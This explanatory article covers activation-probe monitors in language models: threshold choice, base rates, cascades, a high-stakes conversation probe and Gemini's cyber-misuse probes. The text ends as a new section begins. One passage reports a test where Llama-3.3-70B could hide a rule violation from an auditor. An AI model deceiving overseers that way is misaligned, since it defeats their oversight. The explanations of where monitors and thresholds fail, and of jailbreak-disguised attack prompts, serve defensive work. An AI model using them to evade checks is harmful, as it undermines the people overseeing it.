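# Using concept detectors inside language models to trigger monitoring and intervention

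## How a detected concept can trigger an action

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which contain information about the text it is given, such as what language it is in or whether it asks for malware. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and returns a score for one such concept. Probes began as research tools. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed using them to study what a network's intermediate layers contribute, and noted that they could reveal faults that don't show up in the network's overall error rate.

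More recently, developers have begun to use the score to trigger actions. A program compares the score with a cut-off and, if it is high enough, passes the conversation to another classifier or a person, sends the request to a weaker model, or withholds the answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research informed probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini, Google's language model. How strongly a score justifies an action depends partly on the probe's quality, but much more on how rare the concept is and how serious a mistaken action would be.

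### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write the rest of the computation as

A₁(X) = E(X),  A_ℓ(X) = B_ℓ(A_ℓ₋₁(X)),  f(X) = R(A_L(X)).

Here X is the text as a sequence of tokens. The embedding E turns each token into a list of k numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks B, usually called layers, each of which takes the previous output and returns new lists of the same length. The readout R converts the final lists into probabilities for the next token. The activations are the A's, one list of k numbers for every token at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, k is 4,096, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about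 four million numbers at each layer.

Each list defines a point in k-dimensional space. The blocks mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the point for the last word of a request also reflects the words before it. If texts that contain a concept tend to fall in one region and texts without it in another, a flat boundary may separate the two, and the direction across that boundary is a concept vector. Experiments have found that many concepts can be separated well enough for this to be useful, but this is not guaranteed, so each new concept has to be checked.

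### Training a probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a plain version of the recipe, for a probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The training material is XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts with labels. Its 200 unsafe prompts use the same alarming words as its 250 safe ones, so that a question about killing a person has a counterpart about killing a computer process. Tsatsos runs each prompt through the model, picks one layer, and averages the activations over the last eight tokens. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is a list x of 4,096 numbers per prompt, which Tsatsos rescales so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large. A standard fitting procedure, logistic regression, then looks for a weight vector w, with one weight per coordinate, and an offset b such that

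score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

comes out near 1 for the unsafe prompts and near 0 for the safe ones. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results; the sigmoid squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, the cross-entropy, which is −log(score) for a harmful example and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one, so that a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Training leaves the language model itself untouched. It produces 4,097 numbers and nothing else.

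The difference of means is another way to get a detector, and it requires no fitting. Researchers subtract the average activation of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones and use the resulting direction as w. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without labels, to represent each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then search the dictionary for an entry that matches the concept. Nonlinear predictors can learn a curved boundary. Beaglehole and colleagues fit one to every layer, combine the results, and need as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

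A supervised detector learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the concept its developer intended. It may, for example, learn vocabulary. To test for this, Tsatsos trained a second classifier on only the text of the prompts and compared it with the probes by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On XSTest, the probes for four models scored 0.878 to 0.931, and the text classifier scored 0.728. On prompts from OR-Bench, another public set that neither the probes nor the text classifier had trained on, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640, so the probe for one model was only 0.03 better. These probes apparently respond partly to wording typical of harmful requests, which harmless requests can also contain.

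### From a score to an alarm

In a working system, the model first computes activations, and the probe then turns each token's activations into a score. An aggregation rule combines these scores into one, and a threshold converts the result into a yes or a no. A yes may lead to escalation, in which a person or a classifier that uses more compute examines the item, and eventually to an intervention, which changes what the user or the model can do.

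How the token scores are combined affects what a detector catches. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten contain a harmful request and score +5 (before the sigmoid), while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.94, so the detector misses the request. The maximum is +5, so the detector catches it, but with the maximum a single odd token can also cause a false alarm, and this is more likely in longer texts. Kramár and colleagues describe several compromises. One is a moving average that gives equal weight to each new token's score and the previous average, with the highest value reached as the final score. Another averages the scores in every window of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the largest average. In an attention probe, training also determines how much weight each token gets.

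The threshold then sets the balance between false alarms and misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces the first and increases the second. A score of 0.5 is the natural default, but it isn't necessarily the right choice. Tsatsos found that at this threshold the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one set of prompts also didn't suit another. The value that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

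Operators more often start from a budget for false alarms. They score a collection of harmless examples that the probe has not trained on, and set the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them exceed it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how many examples this takes. To be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is no more than α, one needs at least

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

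independent harmless examples, and that is when the threshold sits at the highest score among them. For a 5% budget m is 59. For 1% the same formula gives 299, and for 0.1% nearly 3,000. The guarantee covers false alarms alone and is silent on how many harmful items the threshold catches. It also lapses if the examples do not resemble the traffic.

The false positive budget also has to be set for the unit that the action affects. If a system checks a task n times, and each check has a false positive rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ when the checks are independent. Gao points out that this comes to 40% for ten checks at a 5% rate. A developer who measures 5% on single messages and then deploys a system that halts whole tasks will halt more tasks by mistake than expected.

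The AUC doesn't reflect any of this, because it averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless items and uses no threshold. In one of Gao's tests, a probe had to predict whether a software agent would carry out instructions an attacker had planted in its input. Its AUC was 0.92, but at the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. The test was small, with two fewer cases than Gao had set beforehand as sufficient. This kind of failure can happen because a false-alarm budget puts the threshold near the top of the range of scores, where a few high-scoring harmless items can push it above most of the harmful ones.

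A fixed threshold can also become unreliable when the underlying language model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, then measured the rate again after replacing the model with an updated version. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058, so a developer monitoring only AUC would have missed the problem.

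### What an alarm can set off

The actions an operator can take differ mainly in what a person loses if the system flags them by mistake. The table lists these actions roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Action | What happens | Cost of a false alarm | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The system stores the flag, perhaps with the exchange | Storage and some privacy; the user notices nothing | Yes, by deletion |
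| Escalate | A costlier classifier examines the exchange | Computing time, possibly a short delay | There is little to undo |
| Human review | A person reads the exchange | Staff time, and a stranger has read a private conversation | No, though no other harm need follow |
| Steer | Software changes the activations while the model runs | A distorted or weaker answer, often without the user's knowledge | For later answers, yes; someone may already have relied on the first |
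| Abstain | The model gives no answer where it would probably be wrong | The user goes without an answer that was in fact correct | Yes, if the user can ask again or look elsewhere |
| Fall back | A less capable model answers | Worse work, which the user may or may not notice | Yes, by a retry or by verified access |
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | Legitimate work stops | Partly, by rephrasing or by appeal |
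| Stop the run | The system halts an agent in the middle of a task | Lost work, and perhaps files or accounts in a half-changed state | One can restart the task, but its side effects remain |
| Restrict the account | The user loses some or all access | Loss of a tool on which a job may depend | On appeal, though nobody returns the lost time |

Parts of the ranking are debatable. Someone who has discussed an illness with a chatbot may well prefer a refusal over human review. With logging, escalation and review, the user can carry on in the meantime if the operator lets the answer through while the check runs. With steering and the actions ranked after it, a false alarm changes what the user gets.

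OpenAI warns developers on its *Cyber Safety* page that automated detection may mistake security professionals' ordinary work for abuse and reroute their requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's help pages, users may see a notice that the request needs extra safety checks, with the option to retry on a faster but less capable model, or a notice that the content cannot be shown. Recent account activity can contribute to these notices, so one false alarm may make another more likely.

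Account bans are the only action on this list for which a company publishes large numbers. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the developer of the Claude models banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans equal roughly one in ten appeals, but well under 1% of all bans. Neither figure is a false positive rate for probes, because the bans cover every reason Anthropic has for closing an account, including sign-ups from unsupported countries, and most people who lose an account never appeal, either because they deserved the ban or because they did not bother. Still, Anthropic reversed tens of thousands of decisions at the severe end of the list. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, users banned under the usage policy can still log in to export their data, which limits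 the damage a little.

When does acting on a flag do more good than harm? *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) derives a rule for a narrow case, in which a monitor flags a step of a model's reasoning as a probable error and software inserts a marker of low confidence to make the model reconsider. The rule is easy to state in general terms. Let π be the precision of the monitor, meaning the share of flagged items that really are positive. If acting on a true flag gains G and acting on a false one loses C, then acting pays on average only when πG exceeds (1 − π)C, that is, when

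π > C / (G + C).

A mistaken log entry does almost no harm, so almost any precision is enough for logging. If a wrongful suspension does as much harm as a rightful one prevents, more than half of the flags must be correct for suspensions to do more good than harm. The required precision therefore rises down the table, unless the harm the flag is meant to prevent also rises.

### Why most alarms are false

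A probe's score can be read as its precision only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are positive. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) checked the calibration of probes that estimate whether a conversation has serious consequences for somebody. Calibration varied between datasets and was particularly poor on conversations about mental health. Overall, the scores were too low compared with a large language model's ratings. Even perfect calibration holds only for the mix of examples on which it was measured. For example, if a probe is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that an exchange in that set is harmful, but only about a one in 2,500 chance in traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful.

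The reason is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. If a service handles 10 million exchanges and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful exchanges and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A probe that catches 90% of the harmful ones, with a false positive rate of 1%, raises 900 true alarms and 99,990 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. With about 111 false alarms for every true one, an automatic intervention would be justified under the rule above only if the benefit of one true catch exceeded the harm of 111 mistakes. A better catch rate would hardly help, because even a probe that missed nothing would have a precision of about 1%. Raising precision to 50% while still catching 90% of harmful exchanges would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 11,000.

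Much of the published evidence looks better than this because it assumes a higher base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by a model, explicitly assumes a base rate of 8% when it reports precision. At that rate, the imaginary probe from the last paragraph would have a precision of 89%. But a weak detector can produce mostly false alarms even at moderate base rates. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models as checkers of academic citations, found that when 2% of entries were faulty, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 were false alarms. A flag therefore raised the probability that an entry was faulty only from 2% to about 4%.

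The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a second classifier that uses more compute examines only the exchanges the probe has flagged. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and lets through 1% of the false ones, 855 of the 900 true alarms remain, along with about 1,000 of the 99,990 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 46%, but the cascade misses 45 harmful exchanges in addition to the 100 the probe missed. The probe is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful exchange as a harmless one, and the second classifier is 95 times as likely to confirm a true alarm as a false one. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9,999 by both ratios raises them to slightly below even.

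They multiply in full only if the two classifiers err independently. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive the same multiplication for two-stage scoring in automated security testing, and show that the gain shrinks as the errors become correlated, until the cascade performs no better than one stage. There is good reason to expect correlation here, because the only harmless exchanges that reach the second classifier are those the probe flagged, such as a student's exercise on computer viruses or a thriller writer's question about poison. The features that caused the probe's errors may cause the second classifier to err as well. If it lets through 20% of these exchanges instead of 1%, about 20,000 false alarms remain beside the 855 true ones, and precision falls to 4%.

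Correlation has one benefit: if the harmful exchanges that the probe catches are mostly blatant, the second classifier will confirm nearly all of them. But this can add at most 45 true alarms, too few to offset tens of thousands of false ones. To find a cascade's precision, a developer therefore has to measure the second classifier's error rate on the exchanges the first one flags, rather than on ordinary traffic.

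A cascade does not have to send every flagged exchange to a language model. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets through exchanges that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as harmful, and uses a language model to decide only those in between. Skipping the language model above the upper threshold saves money, but the system then acts on the probe alone, so that threshold has to be high enough to keep false alarms rare.

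### Why the probe comes first, and who can run one

A language model could also do the first check, and would often do it better than a probe, but Kramár and colleagues observe that having a second model of similar ability read every exchange could double the cost of the service. A probe needs only activations, which the model already computes to answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe adds about 4,096 multiplications per token to a computation that uses each of eight billion parameters about once, an increase of less than one part in a million. Fetching the activations can add some delay, but Gao detected none when the model handled one request at a time and measured 0.067% when it handled eight together.

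Gao notes that activations follow deterministically from the model and its input, so anyone with the full input, including hidden instructions, and unlimited skill at analysing it could predict the concept at least as well without them. The activations still offer a practical advantage, because the model has already done much of the analysis and a classifier with a few thousand weights can use the results. This advantage has to be shown by comparing the probe with a good text classifier on the same examples.

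The same dependence on activations restricts who can use a probe. Someone who reaches a model through a commercial interface normally receives text but not activations, and so cannot run one. Probes are therefore limited to the developer, auditors the developer gives access to, and anyone running a model with public weights. The dependence on activations also ties a probe to its model. The weight vector w refers to particular coordinates at a particular layer, and a model with a different width or training history may have nothing comparable there. Probes sometimes still work on a different model. Tsatsos moved probes unchanged from four base models to later versions of those models, and they kept nearly all of their AUC. But that comparison tested only ranking. At the default threshold, the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts in one group of later models,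 while the originals had flagged 29% to 42% on their own models.

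## A cheap first filter for high-stakes conversations

A developer can use a probe to detect a broad concept that many kinds of trouble share, and leave a later stage to work out which kind it is. In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues at the research programme LASR Labs chose "high-stakes" conversations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* defines these as contexts which indicate that a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, as when a chatbot gives medical or investment advice. The definition does not depend on anyone's intentions, so a patient asking about a dose and a criminal asking how to launder money both qualify.

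### Making and labelling the examples

The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the training data. When they asked for high- and low-stakes messages directly, particular words revealed which were which, so they divided the job into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations involving similar people and subjects. In one pair, the high-stakes situation is that a teacher and her class discover a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea, and the low-stakes one is that pupils are losing interest in their teacher's composting project. GPT-4o then turned each situation into a message in a prescribed tone, style, length and language, keeping the two messages in a pair as similar as possible. Finally, it rated each message's stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages with stakes ratings of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8.

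They also trained a classifier on word counts alone and removed the messages that relied most on telltale words, such as "crisis" in high-stakes messages and "minor" in low-stakes ones. This classifier labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so the words alone were often enough to predict the label. But on outside data, a similar classifier did far worse than the probe, which suggests that the probe had learned more than a list of words. The final training set had about 8,000 messages.

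The team tested on six existing collections, including harmful requests to chatbots, medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and conversations in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o labelled these too. When the researchers checked 20 examples from each collection by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. On one collection of multilingual prompts, two people agreed only 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

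The test conversations were easier to classify than real traffic, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases and made half of each collection high-stakes. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by matching GPT-4o's labels, whether or not those labels were correct.

### Which tokens count

The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The team compared six ways of combining token scores into one score for the conversation: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens, and two weighted averages (softmax and attention).

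In the softmax probe, each token s has a score z_s = θ·a_s, where a_s is its list of activations and θ is the learned concept vector. The score for the conversation is

Σ_s p_s z_s, where p_s = exp(z_s/φ) / Σ_t exp(z_t/φ).

The weights p_s add up to 1, and tokens with higher scores get more weight. The temperature φ controls how much more. A very high temperature gives the ordinary mean, and a temperature near zero gives the maximum. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt, where the mean was −0.94 and the maximum +5, softmax gives about −0.81 at φ = 5, the value the team used, and +3.8 at φ = 1. (The number 5 means little by itself, since training can also scale θ up or down.)

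The attention probe learns two vectors, one for how much a token should count and one for what it indicates about the stakes:

Σ_s p_s v_s, where p_s = exp(q_s) / Σ_t exp(q_t), q_s = θ_q·a_s and v_s = θ_v·a_s.

This allows the probe to give a token a high stakes score but little weight. In one example from the paper, the word "jammer" had a high stakes score, but "research" and "purposes" got most of the weight, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. That is sensible if the research is real, but someone lying about doing research might get the same classification by using the same words.

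Attention, softmax and the plain mean performed best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation rather than its most alarming word. The differences among these three were small, and the ranking has not held up in every test. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compared pooling rules on the same six collections with two smaller models and found that no rule was best on all six.

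### A good ranking and a usable trigger

The best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.916 on the six collections, so they ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one from the same collection about 92% of the time. AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages, so performance dropped modestly on outside data.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares the probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models used as monitors. The researchers gave each prompted model the conversation and measured whether it assigned a higher probability to "high-stakes" or "low-stakes" as the continuation. They trained each fine-tuned monitor by updating an entire model on the same synthetic messages. The probes beat the one-billion-parameter models and roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion. The best monitor was Llama-3.3-70B itself, when prompted,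 but the size of its lead is unclear because the paper gives its mean AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

The probe's great advantage is how little computation it needs. The researchers calculate that an attention probe uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an eight-billion-parameter monitor uses about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. The saving disappears if the activations aren't already available, because someone would have to run the 70-billion-parameter model to get them.

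But a detector can rank conversations well and still miss too many high-stakes ones to be a usable trigger. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. These figures are compatible with a high AUROC. If the scores of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.916 would correspond to catching about 35% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, 62% at 5% and 87% at 20%.

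Gao tested this on data from the same project. A text classifier and a probe had almost the same AUROC (0.940 and 0.945), but with thresholds set to allow 5% false positives, the classifier caught 38% of high-stakes inputs and the probe caught 50%. A combination of the two reached an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64%. Gao had only 69 low-stakes examples for setting the thresholds, so each threshold had to be the highest score among them, and the actual false positive rates were 1% or less. Because the test was small, the probe's lead over the text classifier could be due to chance, but the combination's lead was clear.

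AUROC and the catch rate at a given threshold can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory experiment on predicting when a model would refuse a request, Gao trained a monitor specifically to perform well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% budget, its catch rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed for a 5% budget, where the catch rate dropped from 72% to 57%. Changing the training objective therefore doesn't reliably improve a monitor, and developers have to test it at the threshold they will use.

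### Passing on the uncertain cases

At a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, the probes catch far more high-stakes conversations. No service could block that many harmless conversations, but it might be able to check them a second time. The researchers therefore built a cascade. They ranked conversations by probe score, sent the k% closest to the median to a language model, and averaged its score with the probe's. The other conversations kept their probe scores.

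For most of the language models tested, the cascade gave a better AUROC for the same computation, or the same AUROC with a half to a third of the computation. For example, a cascade in which a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read 40% of conversations did as well as that model alone reading all of them. The reduction is much less than a factor of a million because the second stage uses nearly all the computation. The cascade never beat prompted Llama-3.3-70B at its best, but it came close with much less computation.

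Adding a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model improved the results even though it was worse than the probe on its own. This suggests that the two made different mistakes, which a cascade needs. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper by Patel and Wang, had already found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. However, adding a prompted model the same size as the fine-tuned one made the combined score much worse than the probe's.

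Choosing cases near the median works in this experiment because half of the conversations are high-stakes, so the median score is close to the boundary between the two groups. In traffic where 1% of conversations are high-stakes, those near the median are ordinary, and the second model would review them needlessly. The researchers advise against using this selection rule in deployment. There, a filter would send the second model the conversations with the highest scores, or those with scores between two fixed thresholds, as Kramár and colleagues do for Gemini.

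### Where the probe goes wrong

The team also wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand. In one, a user had gone out through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery and asked whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Jokes about serious matters sometimes scored too low, as did requests in ethical-sounding language, such as a plea for "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people in the street scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. This last failure is unsurprising because the probe averages over tokens, so harmless text dilutes the rest.

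Other errors came from missing context. The probes did worse than nearly all the language models on the mental health posts, where very short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" often caused false alarms. In the tool-use conversations, the probes missed cases where the stakes depended on how a company was using the model. For example, a stock price is routine information unless a trading system is about to act on it.

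More training data can fix some of this. McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison favours the probes because the team did not give the language models the same extra training. Still, this is an inexpensive improvement for an operator with a few hundred labelled conversations.

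The probes were poorly calibrated, and their scores understated the stakes, but this hardly matters for ranking. Suppose a probe always returned half the correct probability. A conversation with a 90% chance of being high-stakes would score 0.45, and one with a 60% chance would score 0.30. Halving the scores would not change their order, so it would not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order. But a system that acted only on scores of 0.5 or higher would miss both conversations.

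The error varied between collections, so an operator may not be able to fix it by lowering a single threshold for all of them. The mean AUROC cannot measure this variation because each of the six AUROCs is computed within one collection. McKenzie and colleagues consider the poor calibration tolerable in a filter but say it would need correcting before the scores are used for decisions that users notice.

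### More computation for harder prompts

Using a cascade means choosing, prompting or training, and running a second model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for harmful prompts that can spend more computation on difficult cases without a second model. It averages the activations over the prompt's tokens to get one list of numbers, z. Its truncated polynomial classifier starts with a linear probe on z and can add terms that depend on products of two entries, then three, and so on up to five. These terms let it detect combinations of entries that are more informative together than separately.

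Giving every combination its own weight would be impractical. For Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 5,376 activations per token, there are already about 29 million weights for pairs. The team therefore builds each term from 64 learned directions u_r:

P_k(z) = Σ_r λ_r (z·u_r)^k.

Each degree k has its own directions and coefficients λ_r, and the whole classifier has about 1.4 million weights. The researchers train the linear probe first and freeze it, then train and freeze each higher-degree term in turn to improve on the terms before it, so the classifier can stop after any degree and still give a usable answer.

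When a prompt arrives, the program computes the linear score and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is close enough to either end, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. With a margin of 0.1, for example, it would stop at 0.04 or 0.95 but continue at 0.4. Calibration matters here too, because a confident mistake ends the process early. Oldfield and colleagues found their classifier reasonably well calibrated on test prompts from WildGuardMix, the public dataset they had trained it on. Stopping early did about as well as computing every term for every prompt, and on average used only slightly more weights than the linear probe.

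The table gives F1 scores on WildGuardMix for probes on one layer of Gemma-3-27B and for several language models. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught, and a perfect classifier scores 100.

| Monitor | F1 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial classifier, all terms | 88.5 | 1.4 million |
| Linear probe | 86.9 | 5,377 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.6 | not public |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.2 | not public |
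| o3-mini | 82.0 | not public |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 76.9 | 8 billion |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 69.9 | 2.6 billion |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are guard models, trained specifically to classify unsafe text. The polynomial probe beat them easily, but so did the linear probe. Most of the lead probably comes from the training data, since both probes were trained on WildGuardMix and the language models were not. Oldfield and colleagues point this out and add that they did little to optimise the prompts. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how probes would compare with current monitors.

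The gain over the linear probe was modest. At the best layer for each of four models, it ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points, although accuracy rose by almost ten points for some kinds of harm, such as requests for private information about individuals. The polynomial helped more on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled by different standards, where it reduced the false positive rate from 12.5% to 8.0%. More than half of its alarms there were still false. For example, it flagged a request for bikini wallpapers and another for a love story in which the girl dies. The polynomial's extra terms can't correct a mismatch between two definitions of harm or recover details lost when the activations were averaged, but a second language model can look for those details in the original text.

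### What a high-stakes flag can justify

Oldfield and colleagues' classifier is at least meant to detect harm. A high-stakes flag is much weaker evidence that anyone is doing something wrong. One of the high-stakes messages in the training data comes from a resident of the town with the chemical plant, who begs for advice on gathering evidence before the damage becomes irreversible. The probe should flag this message, but a system that refused to answer it would fail someone who needs help.

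Even a perfect high-stakes probe may have low precision as a detector of misuse. If one high-stakes conversation in 20 were malicious, 95% of the probe's flags would fall on people with legitimate problems, so the flag alone can't justify refusals or account restrictions. Falling back to a weaker model would do harm, because it would give less reliable answers to the people with the most to lose. It would be better to use a stronger model or check the answer before the user sees it. Passing the conversation to a second classifier is also easy to justify, but human review is harder to justify because many of these conversations are very private.

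A high-stakes flag can't replace a deception detector either. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares GPT-4o's stakes ratings with deceptive behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B in several test settings. Deception increased with the stakes in two settings and had no clear relation to them in two others. In a setting where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, it was more likely to report the violation when the stakes were higher. The paper suggests running separate probes for the two concepts, so that a system can respond differently to a high-stakes conversation if the model also appears to be deceiving the user.

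## Choosing thresholds for the cyber-misuse probes in Gemini

A high-stakes flag doesn't show whether anyone is doing anything wrong. Developers train cyber-misuse probes to detect wrongdoing, so a flag from one is a better reason to intervene, but a false alarm is also closer to an accusation. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described building probes to detect requests that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. They studied inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's 2025 models. To choose a threshold, they weighted each kind of mistake by how bad it was and looked for the threshold with the lowest weighted total.

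### Attack, defence and ordinary code

The same request to find weaknesses in a piece of code could come to Gemini from someone who wrote the code, someone hired to test it, or someone planning to break into a company that uses it. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that the abilities that help defenders find and patch vulnerabilities could also help attackers exploit them. Kramár and colleagues add that harmful prompts look somewhat like ordinary coding requests, which are even more common.

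Some misuse can't be recognised from the prompt. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes an Iranian-backed group that used Gemini to translate local languages and regional phrases. A probe can't distinguish such a request from a tourist's. It can only detect requests whose content suggests an attack, and even for those it needs training examples that mark the boundary between misuse and legitimate use.

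The DeepMind team used three kinds of examples. Ordinary traffic consisted of random coding and chat prompts from Gemini users, with personal information removed, and some of Gemini's training material. The "hard negatives" were harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers exploited a software flaw to breach the credit agency Equifax in 2017, or a request to check code for vulnerabilities before release. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled these requests. The team also generated hard negatives with several turns, in which a conversation about security seems to be turning malicious but never does.

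The attacks included short requests, again labelled by experts, and conversations that start innocently and escalate. Others were disguised versions of the short requests, made either with publicly known jailbreaks (methods for getting past a model's safeguards) or by Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a simulated attacker (an automated red team). For the red-team prompts, another model checked that Gemini's response was still harmful, because disguising a request can remove what made it dangerous.

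Finally, the team made long prompts by adding public code from GitHub to coding requests until they were close to the longest input Gemini can read, averaging over 900,000 tokens. They did the same with attacks, putting the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last body of code.

The training set was small, with about 3,200 examples, no long prompts and only 41 attacks with several turns. This was partly deliberate, because the team wanted to know how probes cope with inputs unlike their training data. They took the ordinary training prompts from one Google product and the later ones from another. They then chose thresholds on a validation set whose ordinary prompts had nothing to do with coding, and tested on ordinary prompts that were all about coding. This test is demanding but sensible, because thresholds moved so badly between datasets in Tsatsos's experiments.

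### A price for each kind of mistake

For a given threshold, let e_i be the error rate on dataset i: the false positive rate if the dataset is harmless, the false negative rate if it contains attacks. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises

Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

on the validation data, where the weight w_i is 50 for ordinary traffic, 5 for attacks and 2 for hard negatives.

Suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 10% of attacks, while a higher one flags 0.1% and misses 20%. Before dividing by the total weight, which is the same for both, the weighted error is 50 × 0.5 + 5 × 10 = 75 for the lower threshold and 50 × 0.1 + 5 × 20 = 105 for the higher one, so the lower threshold is better under this rule. In general, raising the threshold reduces the weighted error only if it adds fewer than ten percentage points of misses for each percentage point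 of false alarms it removes.

The weight of 50 reflects the view that a safety system should almost never disturb people whose requests have nothing to do with security. They make up nearly all of the traffic, and attacks are very rare. The weight of 5 reflects how much disturbance the developer will accept to catch more attacks. The team gives hard negatives a weight of only 2 because it considers occasionally flagging them acceptable. A false alarm rate among security questions therefore counts 25 times less than the same rate in ordinary traffic. Security workers might disagree, since they would get a disproportionate share of these false alarms and their work makes attacks harder.

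Because the weights apply to rates, they don't directly give the relative badness of a single false alarm and a single miss. That depends on the base rate. If p is the share of traffic that is an attack, then with weights of 5 and 50, one missed attack counts as much as

(5/50) × (1 − p)/p

false alarms in ordinary traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, this comes to about 1,000 false alarms. If one in 100 is an attack, it comes to about ten. The same weights can therefore express a very high or a rather low tolerance for disturbing innocent users, and one needs to know the base rate to tell which.

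The weight on hard negatives may not have influenced the thresholds. Neither of the paper's two lists of validation data includes hard negatives. If those lists are complete, the weight of 2 mattered only when the team compared finished classifiers on the test data. Threshold selection would not have penalized a threshold that flagged every security question.

The weighted rule lets the false positive rate rise if this catches enough additional attacks, whereas a false-alarm limit such as Gao's caps it. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard limits too, but found the results confusing because a probe's score could jump when its false positive rate crossed the limit.

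### What happens when the weights change

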